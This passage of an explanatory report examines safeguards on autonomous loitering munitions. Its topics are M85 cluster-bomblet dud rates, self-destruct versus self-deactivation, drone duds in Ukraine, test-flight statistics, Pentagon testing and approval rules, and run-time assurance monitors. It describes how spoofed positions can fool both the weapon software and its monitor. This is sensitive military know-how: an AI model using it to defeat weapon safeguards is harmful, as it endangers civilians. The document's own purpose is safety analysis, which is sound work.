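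The M85 still failed less often than the older American bomblets, which had no self-destruct device and fell on Lebanon in much larger numbers. The United Nations-supported clearance centre there considered 25 percent a realistic failure rate for all types combined. It isn't clear how much of the difference came from the self-destruct device, since the M85 was also newer and better made. On 5 April 2007 an M85 dud killed a woman who disturbed it while working in her garden in the village of Aynata.

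### Are unarmed duds harmless?

The M85's manufacturer also quoted a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06 percent, which counts only duds that have armed, on the assumption that unarmed bomblets are harmless.

Norwegian scientists tested unarmed duds from the 2006 trial by putting each one in a cement mixer for up to half an hour, to imitate rough handling or a journey by lorry. They expected no explosions, but 18 of the 93 M85 duds went off. The fuze was supposed to stay safe if it hadn't fully armed, but shaking could finish arming it.

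This matters for a munition that ditches because it has lost contact. Its designers may count on the warhead being unarmed, which is good protection if the fuze is undamaged. But after a crash, nobody knows where the parts of the fuze have ended up. A reviewer should ask how the fuze behaves if someone moves the munition after the impact, for example in a farmer's trailer.

### A list of features or a failure rate

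Governments at the ban negotiations had to decide whether self-destruction was enough to make a cluster munition acceptable. In the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which they adopted in May 2008, they decided that it wasn't. The convention bans weapons that scatter explosive submunitions, with an exemption in Article 2 for weapons that meet all of five conditions:

- fewer than ten submunitions
- more than four kilograms per submunition
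- submunitions that each detect and attack a single target
- electronic self-destruction
- electronic self-deactivation as well

The M85 meets none of them. It comes 49 to a shell, weighs about 300 grams, can't detect a target, relies on a burning delay instead of electronics and has no battery to run out.

The United States hasn't joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions and has instead relied on a limit on failure rates. A 2008 policy barred its forces, after 2018, from using cluster munitions that left more than 1 percent of their submunitions unexploded. In 2017 the Pentagon dropped that deadline and let commanders approve the use of older types until it had enough replacements. New purchases had to either meet the 1 percent limit or have advanced features that reduce the danger from duds.

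An inspector can check a list of features by opening one weapon, but a feature may be present and not work. A failure rate measures what matters to a farmer, but the M85 shows how much the rate depends on where and how it is measured. King and colleagues doubted that any government could verify a 1 percent limit, because trials can't reproduce every kind of ground, weather and crew error. For a munition with a single warhead, which the convention doesn't cover, a reviewer could reasonably ask for both a backup that shares no parts with the main fuze and a count of duds from the front.

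### Recovering a weapon in an unknown state

Some drones return still carrying their weapons. In precept DSP-12 of its guide for unmanned systems, the U.S. Department of Defense calls for a design that allows safe recovery even if the machine is damaged and the state of its weapons is unknown. In the guide's example, a drone tries to release a weapon, fails, and lands among its ground crew with the weapon still on the rack. The weapon may have received part of its firing sequence. Under the guide, the crew should be able to make both the rack and the weapon safe.

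It also calls for weapons to be "identifiably safed", so that the crew can see that a weapon is safe before they touch it. The indicator also needs to be fail-safe. If a red lamp means "armed", a flat battery turns the lamp off and makes an armed weapon look safe. A coloured flag fixed directly to the fuze's barrier would still show the barrier's position after the power failed.

DSP-12 applies only to machines that someone intends to recover. That normally excludes loitering munitions, so the precept doesn't protect people who find one. DSP-11 is more relevant because its examples of a preset safe state after a failure include "sterilization", weapons engineers' term for making a munition permanently unable to function.

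Self-destruct mechanisms add a danger for disposal teams, because a dud with two ways of detonating has more ways to go off by accident. According to King and colleagues, teams can often make simpler bomblets safe by hand, but not an armed M85. If a munition has a timer, the team also doesn't know whether it is still running. Amended Protocol II addresses a related danger by banning self-deactivating mines whose anti-handling devices, which trigger an explosion when someone tampers with the mine, can still work after the mine has deactivated. A designer could apply the same rule to other munitions, so that no part can explode after the main fuze has gone dead.

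### When self-destruction does the harm

A self-destructing munition explodes without anyone checking who is nearby. The M85 contains only 44 grams of explosive, and its fragments are likely to kill within 10 to 12 metres. A loitering munition can carry several kilograms of explosive. If it loses its link and destroys itself over a village, it could kill the people that self-destruction is supposed to protect.

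Suppose an army loses 100 armed munitions over farmland. Each one that stays live has a 2 percent chance of hurting someone later. Each one that deactivates has a 0.2 percent chance, mainly from fire or people taking it apart. Each one that self-destructs has a 0.5 percent chance of hurting someone when it explodes. The self-deactivation and self-destruction devices each work 90 percent of the time.

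| Device | Incidents when it acts | Incidents from live munitions | Incidents from deactivated munitions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Self-destruction | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Self-deactivation | 0 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

On farmland, either device is much better than none. In a village, where an explosion might have a 5 percent chance of hurting someone, self-destruction would cause about 4.5 incidents by itself. Self-destruction is worth having only where an immediate explosion is less likely to hurt someone than a live munition left there. The calculation leaves out the army's main reason for wanting self-destruction, which is to keep the enemy from capturing the munition and studying its software. Erasing the software and letting the fuze battery run out would achieve much of that without an explosion, although the enemy would still get the hardware.

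The timing of self-destruction can also go wrong. The M85's delay starts to burn in the air, so if the shell opens above about 700 metres, the bomblets explode before they land. A munition that can circle for forty minutes needs a timer that runs longer than its longest mission. If it crashes early, its warhead stays live on the ground until the timer runs out.

### Unexploded drones in Ukraine

Nobody seems to have published a count of unexploded drones in Ukraine, or of the share that fail to explode. The number of flights suggests there are many. Thousands of drones fly along the 1,200-kilometre front every day, according to The Straits Times' *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting*. If 3,000 a day carried warheads and 5 percent of those came down with the warhead intact (both illustrative figures), there would be 150 more unexploded drones each day, or about 55,000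 a year.

Paul Heslop, the United Nations' senior adviser on mine clearance in Ukraine, describes a "massive" rise in munitions delivered by drone. He warns that they could contaminate a larger area than any since American aircraft bombed the Ho Chi Minh Trail during the Vietnam War, according to Digi24's *Ucraina, presărată cu mine terestre la o scară nemaiîntâlnită*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian report. Mines used to lie near trench lines that clearance teams could find on a map, but a jammed drone can fall anywhere within its range.

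Many of these drones carry ordinary mortar bombs, hand grenades and rocket-propelled grenades, according to a United Nations warning reported in El Balad's *تحذير أممي من مخاطر على المدنيين بإعادة تشكيل الطائرات المسيرة لساحة المعركة*. Some scatter submunitions, and some leave munitions that explode after a delay or lie hidden until someone sets them off by accident. Soldiers took most of these warheads from existing stocks, or adapted them, so a fuze may have no link to the drone's battery, and the warhead may still be dangerous after the battery dies.

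Mines and unexploded munitions have harmed 1,688 civilians in Ukraine since the full-scale invasion, and farmers more than any other occupation, Katola (2026) reports in *Mines and unexploded munitions have harmed 1,688 civilians since Russia's full-scale invasion*. Casualty figures don't separate drones from other weapons. More than 132,000 square kilometres are still contaminated, according to a Ukrainian state agency cited in The Straits Times' *Man, machine and AI combine in battle to clear Ukraine of mines*. Jamming can slow clearance by cutting off the drones that teams use to survey dangerous ground, and the HALO Trust, a mine-clearing charity, has already lost several, according to Adevărul's *Cum folosește Ucraina inteligența artificială pentru a curăța terenurile minate*.

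Better records would help. Amended Protocol II requires armies to record the area, number and type of the mines they scatter, when they scattered them and when the mines should self-destruct. A drone crew could similarly record the last known position of each munition it loses contact with and the time by which the fuze battery should be flat. But a munition that loses contact with ten minutes of power left can fly another 30 kilometres, and a spoofed position would send the search party to the wrong place. In those cases, the time when the battery should run out is more useful than the position, because it applies wherever the munition came down.

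## Testing whether the safeguards hold under combat conditions

Safeguards such as a lost-link response, an expiring permission and a fuze battery that runs flat are useful only if they work in combat. The most direct test is to fly the munition many times and count the failures. This takes more flights than most people expect, and the results are weaker evidence if the test conditions differ from combat.

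### What a clean record proves

Suppose the munition fails to carry out its lost-link response on a fraction p of flights. If the flights are independent, the probability that n of them all go well is

(1 − p)^n

After n clean flights, a reviewer can rule out any value of p that would have made such a record very unlikely. Engineers usually set the cut-off at 5 percent. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for a small p gives

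p ≈ 3/n

The three million tests for a fuze come from this rule. For the munition, 300 flights without a failure support the claim that its failure rate is below 1 percent. The true rate may still be uncomfortably high, because a munition that fails on average once in 300 flights has more than a one-in-three chance of completing 300 without a failure.

Each failure raises the number of flights needed to support a rate below 1 percent:

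| Failures | Flights needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 300 |
| 1 | about 470 |
| 2 | about 630 |

The team should fix the number of flights in advance. If it sees one failure in 300 flights and keeps flying until the record looks good enough, it weakens the claim, because every extension gives a bad munition another chance to pass. A good munition can also easily fail the test. One that fails on average once in 200 flights, half the rate the limit allows, has only a 22 percent chance of completing 300 flights without a failure.

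The formula also assumes that future flights will resemble the trials. If snow causes a failure, no number of test flights without snow will reveal it. The M85 bomblet failed about ten times as often in Lebanon as in the Norwegian army's trial on hard gravel.

Testers can vary the conditions, but each condition then gets fewer flights. If the team playing the enemy jams only 30 of the 300 flights and none fails, the results can show only that the failure rate under jamming is below about 10 percent. Four yes-or-no conditions, such as jamming, darkness, fog and snow, make 16 combinations. Showing a failure rate below 1 percent in each would take 4,800 flights without a failure, and every flight that ends in a dive destroys a munition.

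### Old jammers and crowded airwaves

In late June 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, tested drones and radios from five companies near Fort Wainwright in Alaska. The trial was part of Artemis, a project to find cheap, long-range strike drones that could work through jamming and spoofing, according to Arctic Today's *Jammed and confused*. Defense News' *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing* (2025) reports that most of the companies were flying their equipment outside a laboratory for the first time. Several at first had trouble tracking targets and following their routes. Jamming caused some of these problems and immature technology caused the rest, so counting failed flights would not have measured resistance to jamming.

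The jamming was also weaker than DIU had hoped. Much of the Army's equipment was more than 20 years old and designed for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. It was poorly suited to disrupting command links, and by the end of the second day the testers had shifted their focus from those links to satellite navigation. A drone that kept its command link in Alaska had therefore passed an easy test. It may also never have lost its command link and satellite navigation at the same time, which is the case that worries a safety reviewer most.

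DIU wanted small companies to test in the field far more often, alongside the soldiers who would use their drones. Trent Emeneker, who leads several of its autonomy projects, most wanted to test in Ukraine, but official American trials there could not get approval. Earlier that summer, DIU had set up a Range Strike Group to find out what was delaying trials at home. Tests that interfere with satellite navigation or communications need approval under rules set by the Pentagon and the federal aviation and communications agencies. Many military ranges lack suitable equipment, and complex weapons programmes compete for time on the best ones.

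The group hoped to find new sites and to ease some rules in remote areas, where jamming affects fewer people. When Defense News wrote about it, the group was still defining the problem.

Access to test ranges has since improved. The U.S. Army's *Army opens premier test ranges to private industry for rapid innovation* (2026) announced that companies without a government contract could book time at four ranges in the United States and one in Morocco. The Army scheduled a test at Camp Grayling, Michigan, for the week of 13 September, under conditions like those in Ukraine, and expected to repeat it every quarter. Companies use these ranges for their own research, so a good result there isn't independent evidence, but testing gives them a chance to find faults early.

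A test range, unlike the front, can also repeat the same conditions. Michael Stoltenberg, who supports radio testing at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, told the U.S. Army that his team can recreate exactly the same radio environment when a customer returns with a repaired system. This is the right way to check a repair, but passing the same test again is weak evidence that the system will work against an enemy who changes tactics.

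### When an update cancels the evidence

Suppose the munition's software mistakes snow-covered tractors for tanks, and the maker retrains it with more winter pictures. The new version may handle the tractors better, but the 300 flights without a failure were flown with the old version, which may have treated lorries in summer differently. If the maker releases an update every month, repeating the full trial each time would take 3,600 flights a year.

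The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational and live-fire testing of military AI, warns that training repeatedly on the same data can produce different models. Testers must also consider how compressing a model to fit a different computer, as engineers might for a cheap munition, affects it.

Some test results remain valid after a software update. If the new software can't affect the fuze, earlier fuze tests still count. Testers can also run regression tests, which check that the new version still handles cases the old one got right. A computer can run these overnight on recorded images, which costs far less than flight testing. But regression tests catch only mistakes in the recorded cases, so they can't show how the new version will handle a vehicle that isn't in the recordings.

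### What the Pentagon's testing manual requires

The manual took effect on 9 December 2024. One of its most useful requirements is an independent set of test data that shares no examples with the data the developers used. The testers withhold it so that the developers can't tune the system to pass. The set must represent real operations, include unfamiliar examples and allow for erroneous inputs.

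Testing must cover the whole weapon and its operator as well as the AI model. This includes checking whether the operator can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm. Test plans must account for conditions that could push the weapon outside its expected limits, and live-fire tests must include attempts to deceive the software.

The manual's requirements continue after the weapon enters service. The programme manager must set criteria that trigger new tests. Test organisations must help detect data drift, which is a difference between what the sensors encounter and the data used to build the model. They must also support ways to return the weapon to an earlier software version or a safer mode if it performs badly. For munitions, that mostly means changing the software on those still in storage, since a munition out of contact can't receive the older version.

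The Department of Defense doesn't set a required number of trials or an acceptable failure rate in the manual, so test organisations have to decide how much testing is enough. The manual gives "cognitive electronic attack" as an example of what to test but doesn't specifically call for jamming the command link and satellite navigation at the same time. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward, until test procedures for them mature. A munition that learned to steer by reinforcement learning would therefore fall outside the manual, although the directive on autonomous weapons would still require rigorous testing.

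### Introducing faults on purpose

Testers can cause a rare fault deliberately instead of waiting for it to occur. If the counter that ends a munition's permission to attack froze on 1 mission in 10,000, testers would expect to see the fault about three times in 30,000 ordinary flights. If they freeze the counter themselves, they can see how the munition responds on every flight.

Suppose that a second safeguard notices the frozen counter and blocks the attack on all 300 such flights. The reviewer can then put the chance that it fails at below 1 percent, which limits the risk from this fault to

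0.0001 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or one in a million.

For this one fault, 300 flights provide as much evidence as three million would have without introducing the fault artificially. The 1 percent is already the failure rate when the counter has frozen, so multiplying it by the frequency of freezes doesn't assume independence. But the result does depend on a good estimate of that frequency, and on the artificial fault behaving like a real one. A safeguard that reliably catches a frozen counter might miss one that runs at half speed.

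The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends failure path testing, in which testers feed the system invalid inputs, interrupt its network or use up its memory, then check that it handles the error in a controlled way. The guidebook cautions that such tests can miss failures that don't appear immediately. For example, if testers cut off satellite navigation and end the flight two minutes later, they won't see the position error that builds up over ten minutes.

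Testers also need to cut off the munition's supports in combination, not just one at a time. If it relies on its command link, satellite navigation, camera, motion sensors and clock, there are 31 ways to remove one or more of them. Testers should begin with the combinations that a single cause can produce, such as the loss of both the link and satellite navigation to jamming. They should also vary the order in which supports fail. If the link fails first, the munition may start flying home by satellite navigation, then have to change plans when that fails too. Removing both at once wouldn't test this change.

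Engineers can run many of these tests on a bench, with the flight computer connected to artificial sensor signals. That saves munitions but leaves out vibration, cold and loose connectors.

### Did the permission shrink and return?

When a munition doesn't attack, observers on the ground can't tell whether its permission to attack ended as intended or it failed to detect the target. Testers therefore need to put a suitable target in view when the permission should be absent, and to have a record of what the software was permitted to do.

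These invented trials show how a failure could pass unnoticed without such a record:

| What testers do | Correct result | How a failure could pass unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the link, wait for the permission to expire and then show the camera a tank | The permission ends on time | The permission stays, but the camera misses the tank |
| Cut the link and satellite navigation near the village | The munition may still film but not attack | It may still attack, but no vehicle drives past |
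| Restore the link for five seconds | The permission stays withdrawn | It returns briefly while the camera faces a field |
| Restore the link steadily and have the operator confirm | The permission returns | It never returns, which looks like caution |

The last trial matters to the commander, who loses the chance to strike if the permission is never restored. It also matters for safety, because soldiers may switch off a safeguard they think is broken.

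In its guidebook, the Department of Defense recommends "cognitive instrumentation", meaning tools inside the system that record its sensor readings, its picture of the surroundings and the steps behind each decision. These records can help testers tell a coding error from poor training data or a faulty sensor. The department also warns that the volume of data may be overwhelming, and that recording an AI component's internal state may not be enough to explain its choices. The weapon's permissions are easier to record, since the record only has to list the allowed actions and the time of each change. A crashed munition may destroy its own records, so during trials it makes sense to send a copy to the ground over a separate test link that is not jammed.

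### Simulated flights and enemies

A computer can simulate three million missions, but the limit given by the 3/n formula then applies only to the simulation. If the simulation contains no tarpaulins, for example, it can't show the software mistaking a covered tractor for a tank. The manual requires separate checks on any simulation that supports an evaluation, with a focus on how faithfully it represents the weapon and its surroundings. If a simulation correctly predicts how far the munition drifts on 20 real flights, that is some reason to trust its predictions about drift, but not about target recognition.

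Simulation is better for choosing which conditions to test in real flights. The guidebook describes tools that automatically vary the weather, terrain and sensor noise, and others that search for conditions in which the software's behaviour changes sharply. Suppose the recognition score hardly changes until visibility falls to 800 metres, then collapses between 800 and 600 metres. Testers would learn more from 50 real flights in that range than from 50 on a clear day. They can make the first flights with the same software in a cheap substitute, such as a foam model aircraft, although it won't dive like the munition.

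In adversarial testing, a team plays the enemy and looks for ways to make the safeguards fail. This addresses a weakness of random trials, which don't account for an enemy choosing the worst conditions on purpose. The Department of Defense acknowledges in the guidebook that the team's assumptions may not match a real enemy's behavior. It also expects many autonomous systems to need further testing and monitoring after they enter service, partly because many of the most serious failures are very rare. Some of these failures may therefore first appear in combat.

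### A monitor that can take over

Since testing can't cover everything that complex software might do, engineers can put something simpler in charge of its limits. In run-time assurance, a small monitor watches the complex software during the mission and takes over if it is about to cross a limit. For the munition near the village, it might work like this:

1. The complex software proposes a move, such as a turn to the north.
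2. The monitor uses the munition's position, speed and clock to work out whether the move would break a limit on area or time.
3. If the move is within the limits, it goes ahead.
4. If not, the monitor blocks it and switches to a fallback, such as a turn back towards the centre of the search area with attacks locked.
5. The monitor records the switch. The complex software gets control back only under the rules for restoring permission.

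In its 2021 guide for unmanned systems, the U.S. Department of Defense calls such a control a "deterministic checkpoint" and cites an ASTM standard for unmanned aircraft, F3269-17, as an example. Deterministic software always gives the same output for the same input, so engineers can verify the monitor and the fallback thoroughly even if they can't verify the recognition software as thoroughly.

The monitor has to act before the munition reaches the boundary. Suppose the munition needs 200 metres to turn away and another 50 metres to react, and its position may be wrong by 100 metres. The monitor must start turning the munition back 350 metres from the edge. If the search area is a circle five kilometres across, this leaves 74 percent of it for searching. If the position error grows to 500 metres after satellite navigation fails, the margin must grow to 750 metres to keep the village protected,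 which leaves only 49 percent.

### Where the monitor fails

A monitor can't catch an error in data it shares with the software it watches. If spoofing shifts the satellite position by two kilometres, both may calculate that the munition is inside the search area when it is above a village outside it. The monitor would then not intervene, even though it was working as designed.

Suppose the complex software would steer the munition out of the area on 1 mission in 100, and the monitor misses 1 in 1,000 of these errors. With no other failures, the munition would leave the area on 1 mission in 100,000. But suppose spoofing also gives the software and the monitor the same false position on 1 mission in 200, and half of these false positions lead the munition outside the area. It will then leave on about 1 mission in 400, which is 250 times as often, and further testing of the monitor's code would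 not reveal the problem.

The guidebook's list of drawbacks for run-time assurance includes added complexity, computing time and the difficulty of defining safe limits, but not the risk of the monitor sharing a sensor with the system it checks. The closest guidance is precept DSP-10 in the guide for unmanned systems, which covers common-cause failures. A designer could give the monitor its own motion sensors and make it withdraw permission when they disagree with the satellite position. But the motion sensors would sometimes be wrong, and the munition would then miss a target needlessly.

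The monitor can also check only what simple software can check, such as whether the munition has crossed a boundary or passed a deadline. It can't tell a tank from a tractor, because that can't be done reliably with a few simple rules, which is why the munition needs complex recognition software.

The fallback can also be dangerous. The guidebook describes a team that applied STPA, the method that looks for unsafe commands, to a drone flown by a neural network. The drone had been through its mandatory safety reviews but had not begun flight tests. The team found 50 further safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the test procedures. One concern was that the manoeuvre meant to pass control safely from the software to a person might itself be unsafe.

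Test teams also use run-time assurance monitors to protect people and equipment on the range. If they remove the monitor before fielding the munition, their trials will have tested a different system from the one used in combat.

### Keeping safety software separate

Under precept DSP-9, designers should separate safety-significant software from the rest, physically and by function. The U.S. Department of Defense gives the example of an unmanned ground vehicle that runs its stability checks on a different processor from its less predictable navigation software. This separation keeps faults in one program from corrupting the other and reduces the amount of software that needs the strictest checks.

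Running the munition's monitor and permission counter on their own processor also helps with updates, because the maker can retrain the recognition software without changing them, and the earlier evidence about the counter remains useful. The counter may be simple enough for formal verification, a mathematical proof that covers every state the program can reach. According to the guidebook, such proofs can become very expensive for large, complex systems. A proof about the counter also doesn't cover its power supply.

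Under Precept DSP-13, if a weapon's software keeps learning in service, engineers must validate any new behaviour before it can affect safety functions. The weapon may store what it has learned for later study, and under a related precept the operator should be able to switch learning off. Without such controls, munitions that were identical when they left the factory could come to behave differently, and a trial of one would no longer be good evidence about the others.

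The guide isn't entirely consistent on this, because elsewhere it allows learning to stay on during a mission if the likely benefit justifies the risk of using unvalidated decision rules. The two positions are compatible only if the new behaviour can't affect safety. That might be true of a drone learning to save power in cold air, but it is hard to see how it could be true of target recognition, where learning a new outline for "tank" changes what the munition attacks.

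### A robot that switched radios

In *Resilient Control Loops in Autonomous Vehicles Under Adversarial Jamming*, Barajas, Jeardoe and colleagues (2026) measured how Wi-Fi interference affected the movement of a real robot. The small wheeled robot, at Texas A&M University, drove two laps of a square with one-metre sides, at one minute per lap. Eight seconds after it started, the researchers interfered with its Wi-Fi for five seconds.

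They compared three ways of recovering. Two used a single radio, which had to leave one Wi-Fi band and join another after software detected the interference. The third kept two radios connected, one on each band, and sent the traffic through the unaffected one.

| Method | Average recovery time | Path error |
|---|---|---|
| One radio, fixed detection threshold | 6.001 seconds | Not reported |
| One radio, adaptive detection | 2.549 seconds | 2.84 cm |
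| Two radios, adaptive detection | 0.141 seconds | 0.60 cm |

The robot with two radios recovered in 141 milliseconds on average, and its path error was 78.9 percent lower than with one radio and the same detector. On average, both of these methods recovered before the interference ended, but the method with a fixed threshold recovered only after it ended.

The recovery times leave out the time needed to detect the interference. Barajas and colleagues give about 0.6 seconds for the fixed-threshold detector, although their formula and settings give a tiny fraction of that, and they give no figure for the adaptive one. Their claim that the worst lap with two radios beat the best lap with one contradicts their own figures of 0.88 cm and 0.70 cm, respectively. The difference in the averages is still large, and it makes sense that a radio that is already connected can take over faster.

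The experiment used one robot and one type of interference, with 15 runs divided among the methods. Even if all 15 had used two radios and none had failed, the results could not have ruled out a failure rate of about 18 percent. Both radios also connected to the same router, so a router fault would have cut off both. The researchers note that a jammer able to follow the link from one band to the other could defeat this kind of switching, but they didn't test one.

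A munition flying at 50 metres per second covers about 7 metres in 141 milliseconds and about 127 metres in 2.549 seconds, so faster switching would give a late stop order a better chance of arriving in time. It would also let the operator's renewals through, so the munition would keep its permission to attack for longer. The robot had no weapon and no targets, and the researchers measured only how well it kept moving along its path. A similar trial of a munition would also have to block both radios, put a vehicle in front of the camera and record whether the permission ran out on time.

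## Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable

Trials can establish an upper limit on how often the munition fails, but someone still has to decide whether that limit is low enough to launch it near a village. In the United States, safety engineers rate the risk from each hazard and refer it to an official with the authority to accept it. An autonomous weapon may also need approval from some of the Pentagon's most senior officials, and lawyers check whether it is lawful.

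### Who may accept which risk

Under MIL-STD-882E, the American system safety standard, an engineer rates each hazard by severity and by probability. A hazard is catastrophic if it could kill someone, critical if it could leave someone partly disabled or put at least three people in hospital, marginal if it could make someone miss a day's work, and negligible if its effects would be less serious. Each category also has a threshold for financial loss.

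The standard describes the levels of probability in words and gives example figures in an appendix. Together, the two ratings determine the level of risk:

| Probability over one item's life | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
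| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (below 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A programme manager can accept low and medium risks. Serious risks go to the programme executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes, and high risks go to the senior acquisition official of the armed service. For serious and high risks, a representative of the troops who will use the weapon must agree first, but no one has to agree on behalf of the villagers at risk.

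Because any death counts as catastrophic, a programme manager can accept a potentially fatal hazard only if its probability is below one in a million.

### Rating one failure twice

Suppose, for illustration, that the munition drifts over the village and kills the driver of a civilian lorry on 2 percent of the missions where it loses both its command link and satellite navigation. Both failed on 9 percent of the 1,000 missions in the earlier table, whereas assuming independence would give 3 percent.

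| Assumption | Both fail | Driver killed | Probability level | Risk | Who may accept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures are independent | 3% | 0.03 × 0.02 = 0.0006 | Remote | Serious | Programme executive officer |
| Jamming causes both | 9% | 0.09 × 0.02 = 0.0018 | Occasional | High | Senior acquisition official |

The munition is the same in both rows, but assuming independence makes it look three times safer, so a less senior official decides whether to accept the risk. The category changes only because the two results fall on either side of 1 in 1,000. If the driver died in 5 percent of double failures, both results would be rated "occasional" and the risk "high", so the error wouldn't change the rating. A reviewer should report the probability as well as the category.

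The remote level is especially broad, with an upper limit a thousand times its lower one. Without jamming, the munition would kill the driver on about 4 missions in a million. That risk counts as remote, and so does the estimate of 600 in a million that assumes independence. Adding the map-matching camera, which cut double failures to 9 missions in 1,000, would lower the risk from high to serious. Reaching medium would take another 180-fold reduction, which is far too large for any affordable number of test flights to confirm.

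A munition flies only one mission in its life. An army that launched 10,000 of them under the same conditions should expect about 18 such deaths, compared with 6 if the failures were independent. The severity scale also has no rating above catastrophic, so a flaw that sends one munition into a lorry is rated the same as one that sends a hundred munitions into a hundred lorries.

The standard grades software separately because engineers can rarely estimate reliably how likely a single software function is to fail. The grade depends on how much control the software has and how severe the result could be, and it determines how thoroughly engineers must analyse and test the software. Software that can kill someone when nobody can step in gets the strictest grade. If the programme skips any of the required work, it must record the software's contribution to the risk as high.

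### The Pentagon's senior review

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 also requires three officials to approve the weapon before formal development and three to approve it again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first approval, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second.

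At the review before development, the design must account for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, and the test plans must cover possible enemy action. By the review before fielding, engineers must have shown that they can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. There must also be monitoring to catch changes in the weapon's surroundings, data or use that could make it fail.

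Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, and so are supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles. The munition near the village isn't exempt, because its software chooses the vehicle. The crew's earlier selection of "any tank in the search area" doesn't make it semi-autonomous, because that isn't a specific target group. Under the directive's glossary, the term covers a particular formation of tanks but not a model of tank.

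The exemption for supervised weapons also covers networked defences located away from the base they protect, and jamming could cut the link a person uses to supervise them. These weapons must still follow the directive's general policy and pass the ordinary approvals, but the three senior officials may never examine what happens when supervision stops.

The directive aims to keep unintended engagements to an acceptable level but gives no figure. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. It requires clear procedures for operators to switch functions on and off, and the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. It doesn't require the procedures or this ability to work without a command link, although the clause on ending an engagement partly covers that problem. It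 also requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which can mean setting limits before launch instead of approving each attack.

A modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved. If the enemy deploys stronger jammers but the weapon hasn't changed, the monitoring rules apply, which can lead to more testing.

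### Whether the weapon is lawful

The directive requires a preliminary legal review before development and a complete one before fielding. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions similarly requires many other countries to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States hasn't joined that protocol and reviews weapons under its own policy.

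Lawyers ask whether soldiers can direct the weapon at a specific military target and limit its effects as the law requires. A low accident rate doesn't answer either question. A munition that reliably hits every lorry it detects may be unlawful to use on a road that civilians share. A munition that sometimes detonates in its launch tube has a terrible safety record but may still be lawful.

Software updates are also a problem because retraining can change what the munition attacks after lawyers have reviewed it. In *Human Responsibility and Accountability*, a study for the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, Horan, Ellison and Spangenberg (2026) call for continuous legal review of weapons that undergo material changes.

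### A revision ordered within 90 days

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on artificial intelligence in national security. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and called for annual reviews, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no revised directive seems to have become public by late November, so it is unclear whether the wording on failures has changed. In any new version, a safety reviewer should first look for the duty to end an engagement, the monitoring regime required before fielding, and the definition of failure, which now names jamming and spoofing.

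On 12 June, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, sent Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth six questions about the revision and asked for answers within two weeks. He was worried by the short deadline and by the memorandum's stated aim of "eliminat[ing] unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". He asked:

- how the new directive would prevent friendly fire
- whether adversaries might use accidents with autonomous weapons to make allies restrict American forces
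- how the department was balancing speed against the danger of enemy manipulation
- what safeguards would protect civilians in host countries
- whether allies had been briefed about such weapons on their territory
- who was responsible for reducing and responding to civilian harm

The question about manipulation is the most relevant to the munition's problem. If an enemy spoofed a hastily fielded weapon over an allied country, the weapon could kill civilians, and the United States might lose a base there. Gallego doesn't present evidence that anyone has planned this, but an enemy would have a clear incentive to try it.

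Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that the directive's definitions need only an update. Existing guidance can still fail if nobody follows it up. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, surveyed ten officials working on ten Pentagon AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the systems continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

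The sample is small, some projects were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. Still, an autonomous weapon can't pass its senior review without a monitoring regime. The Pentagon's responsible AI office, which helps teach such practices, had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February.

### Faster reviews for counter-drone weapons

This autumn, Hegseth also issued a memorandum to speed up the approval of weapons that stop drones. Under it, the armed services will not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Legal reviews should generally take no more than ten days once the lawyers have the information they need. (The Department of War is the administration's name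 for the Department of Defense.)

The rule on repeated reviews is sensible for a fuze with a metal barrier, which behaves the same way at every base. It is riskier for software, because reviewers have to decide whether a retrained model is still the same configuration. It is also unclear from the announcement whether new enemy jamming counts as a material change. If jamming doesn't count, a supervised weapon could keep its approval even after its link has become much less reliable.

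Officials may also give interim or conditional approval when tests support "low or manageable risk". The safety standard's matrix has no "manageable" level, so one official might apply the word to a medium risk and another to a serious one, whereas "low" is a level in the matrix. The announcement includes no requirement about deactivation or human control, but it says the memorandum leaves existing rules on operational use in place and doesn't authorise compromises to safety.

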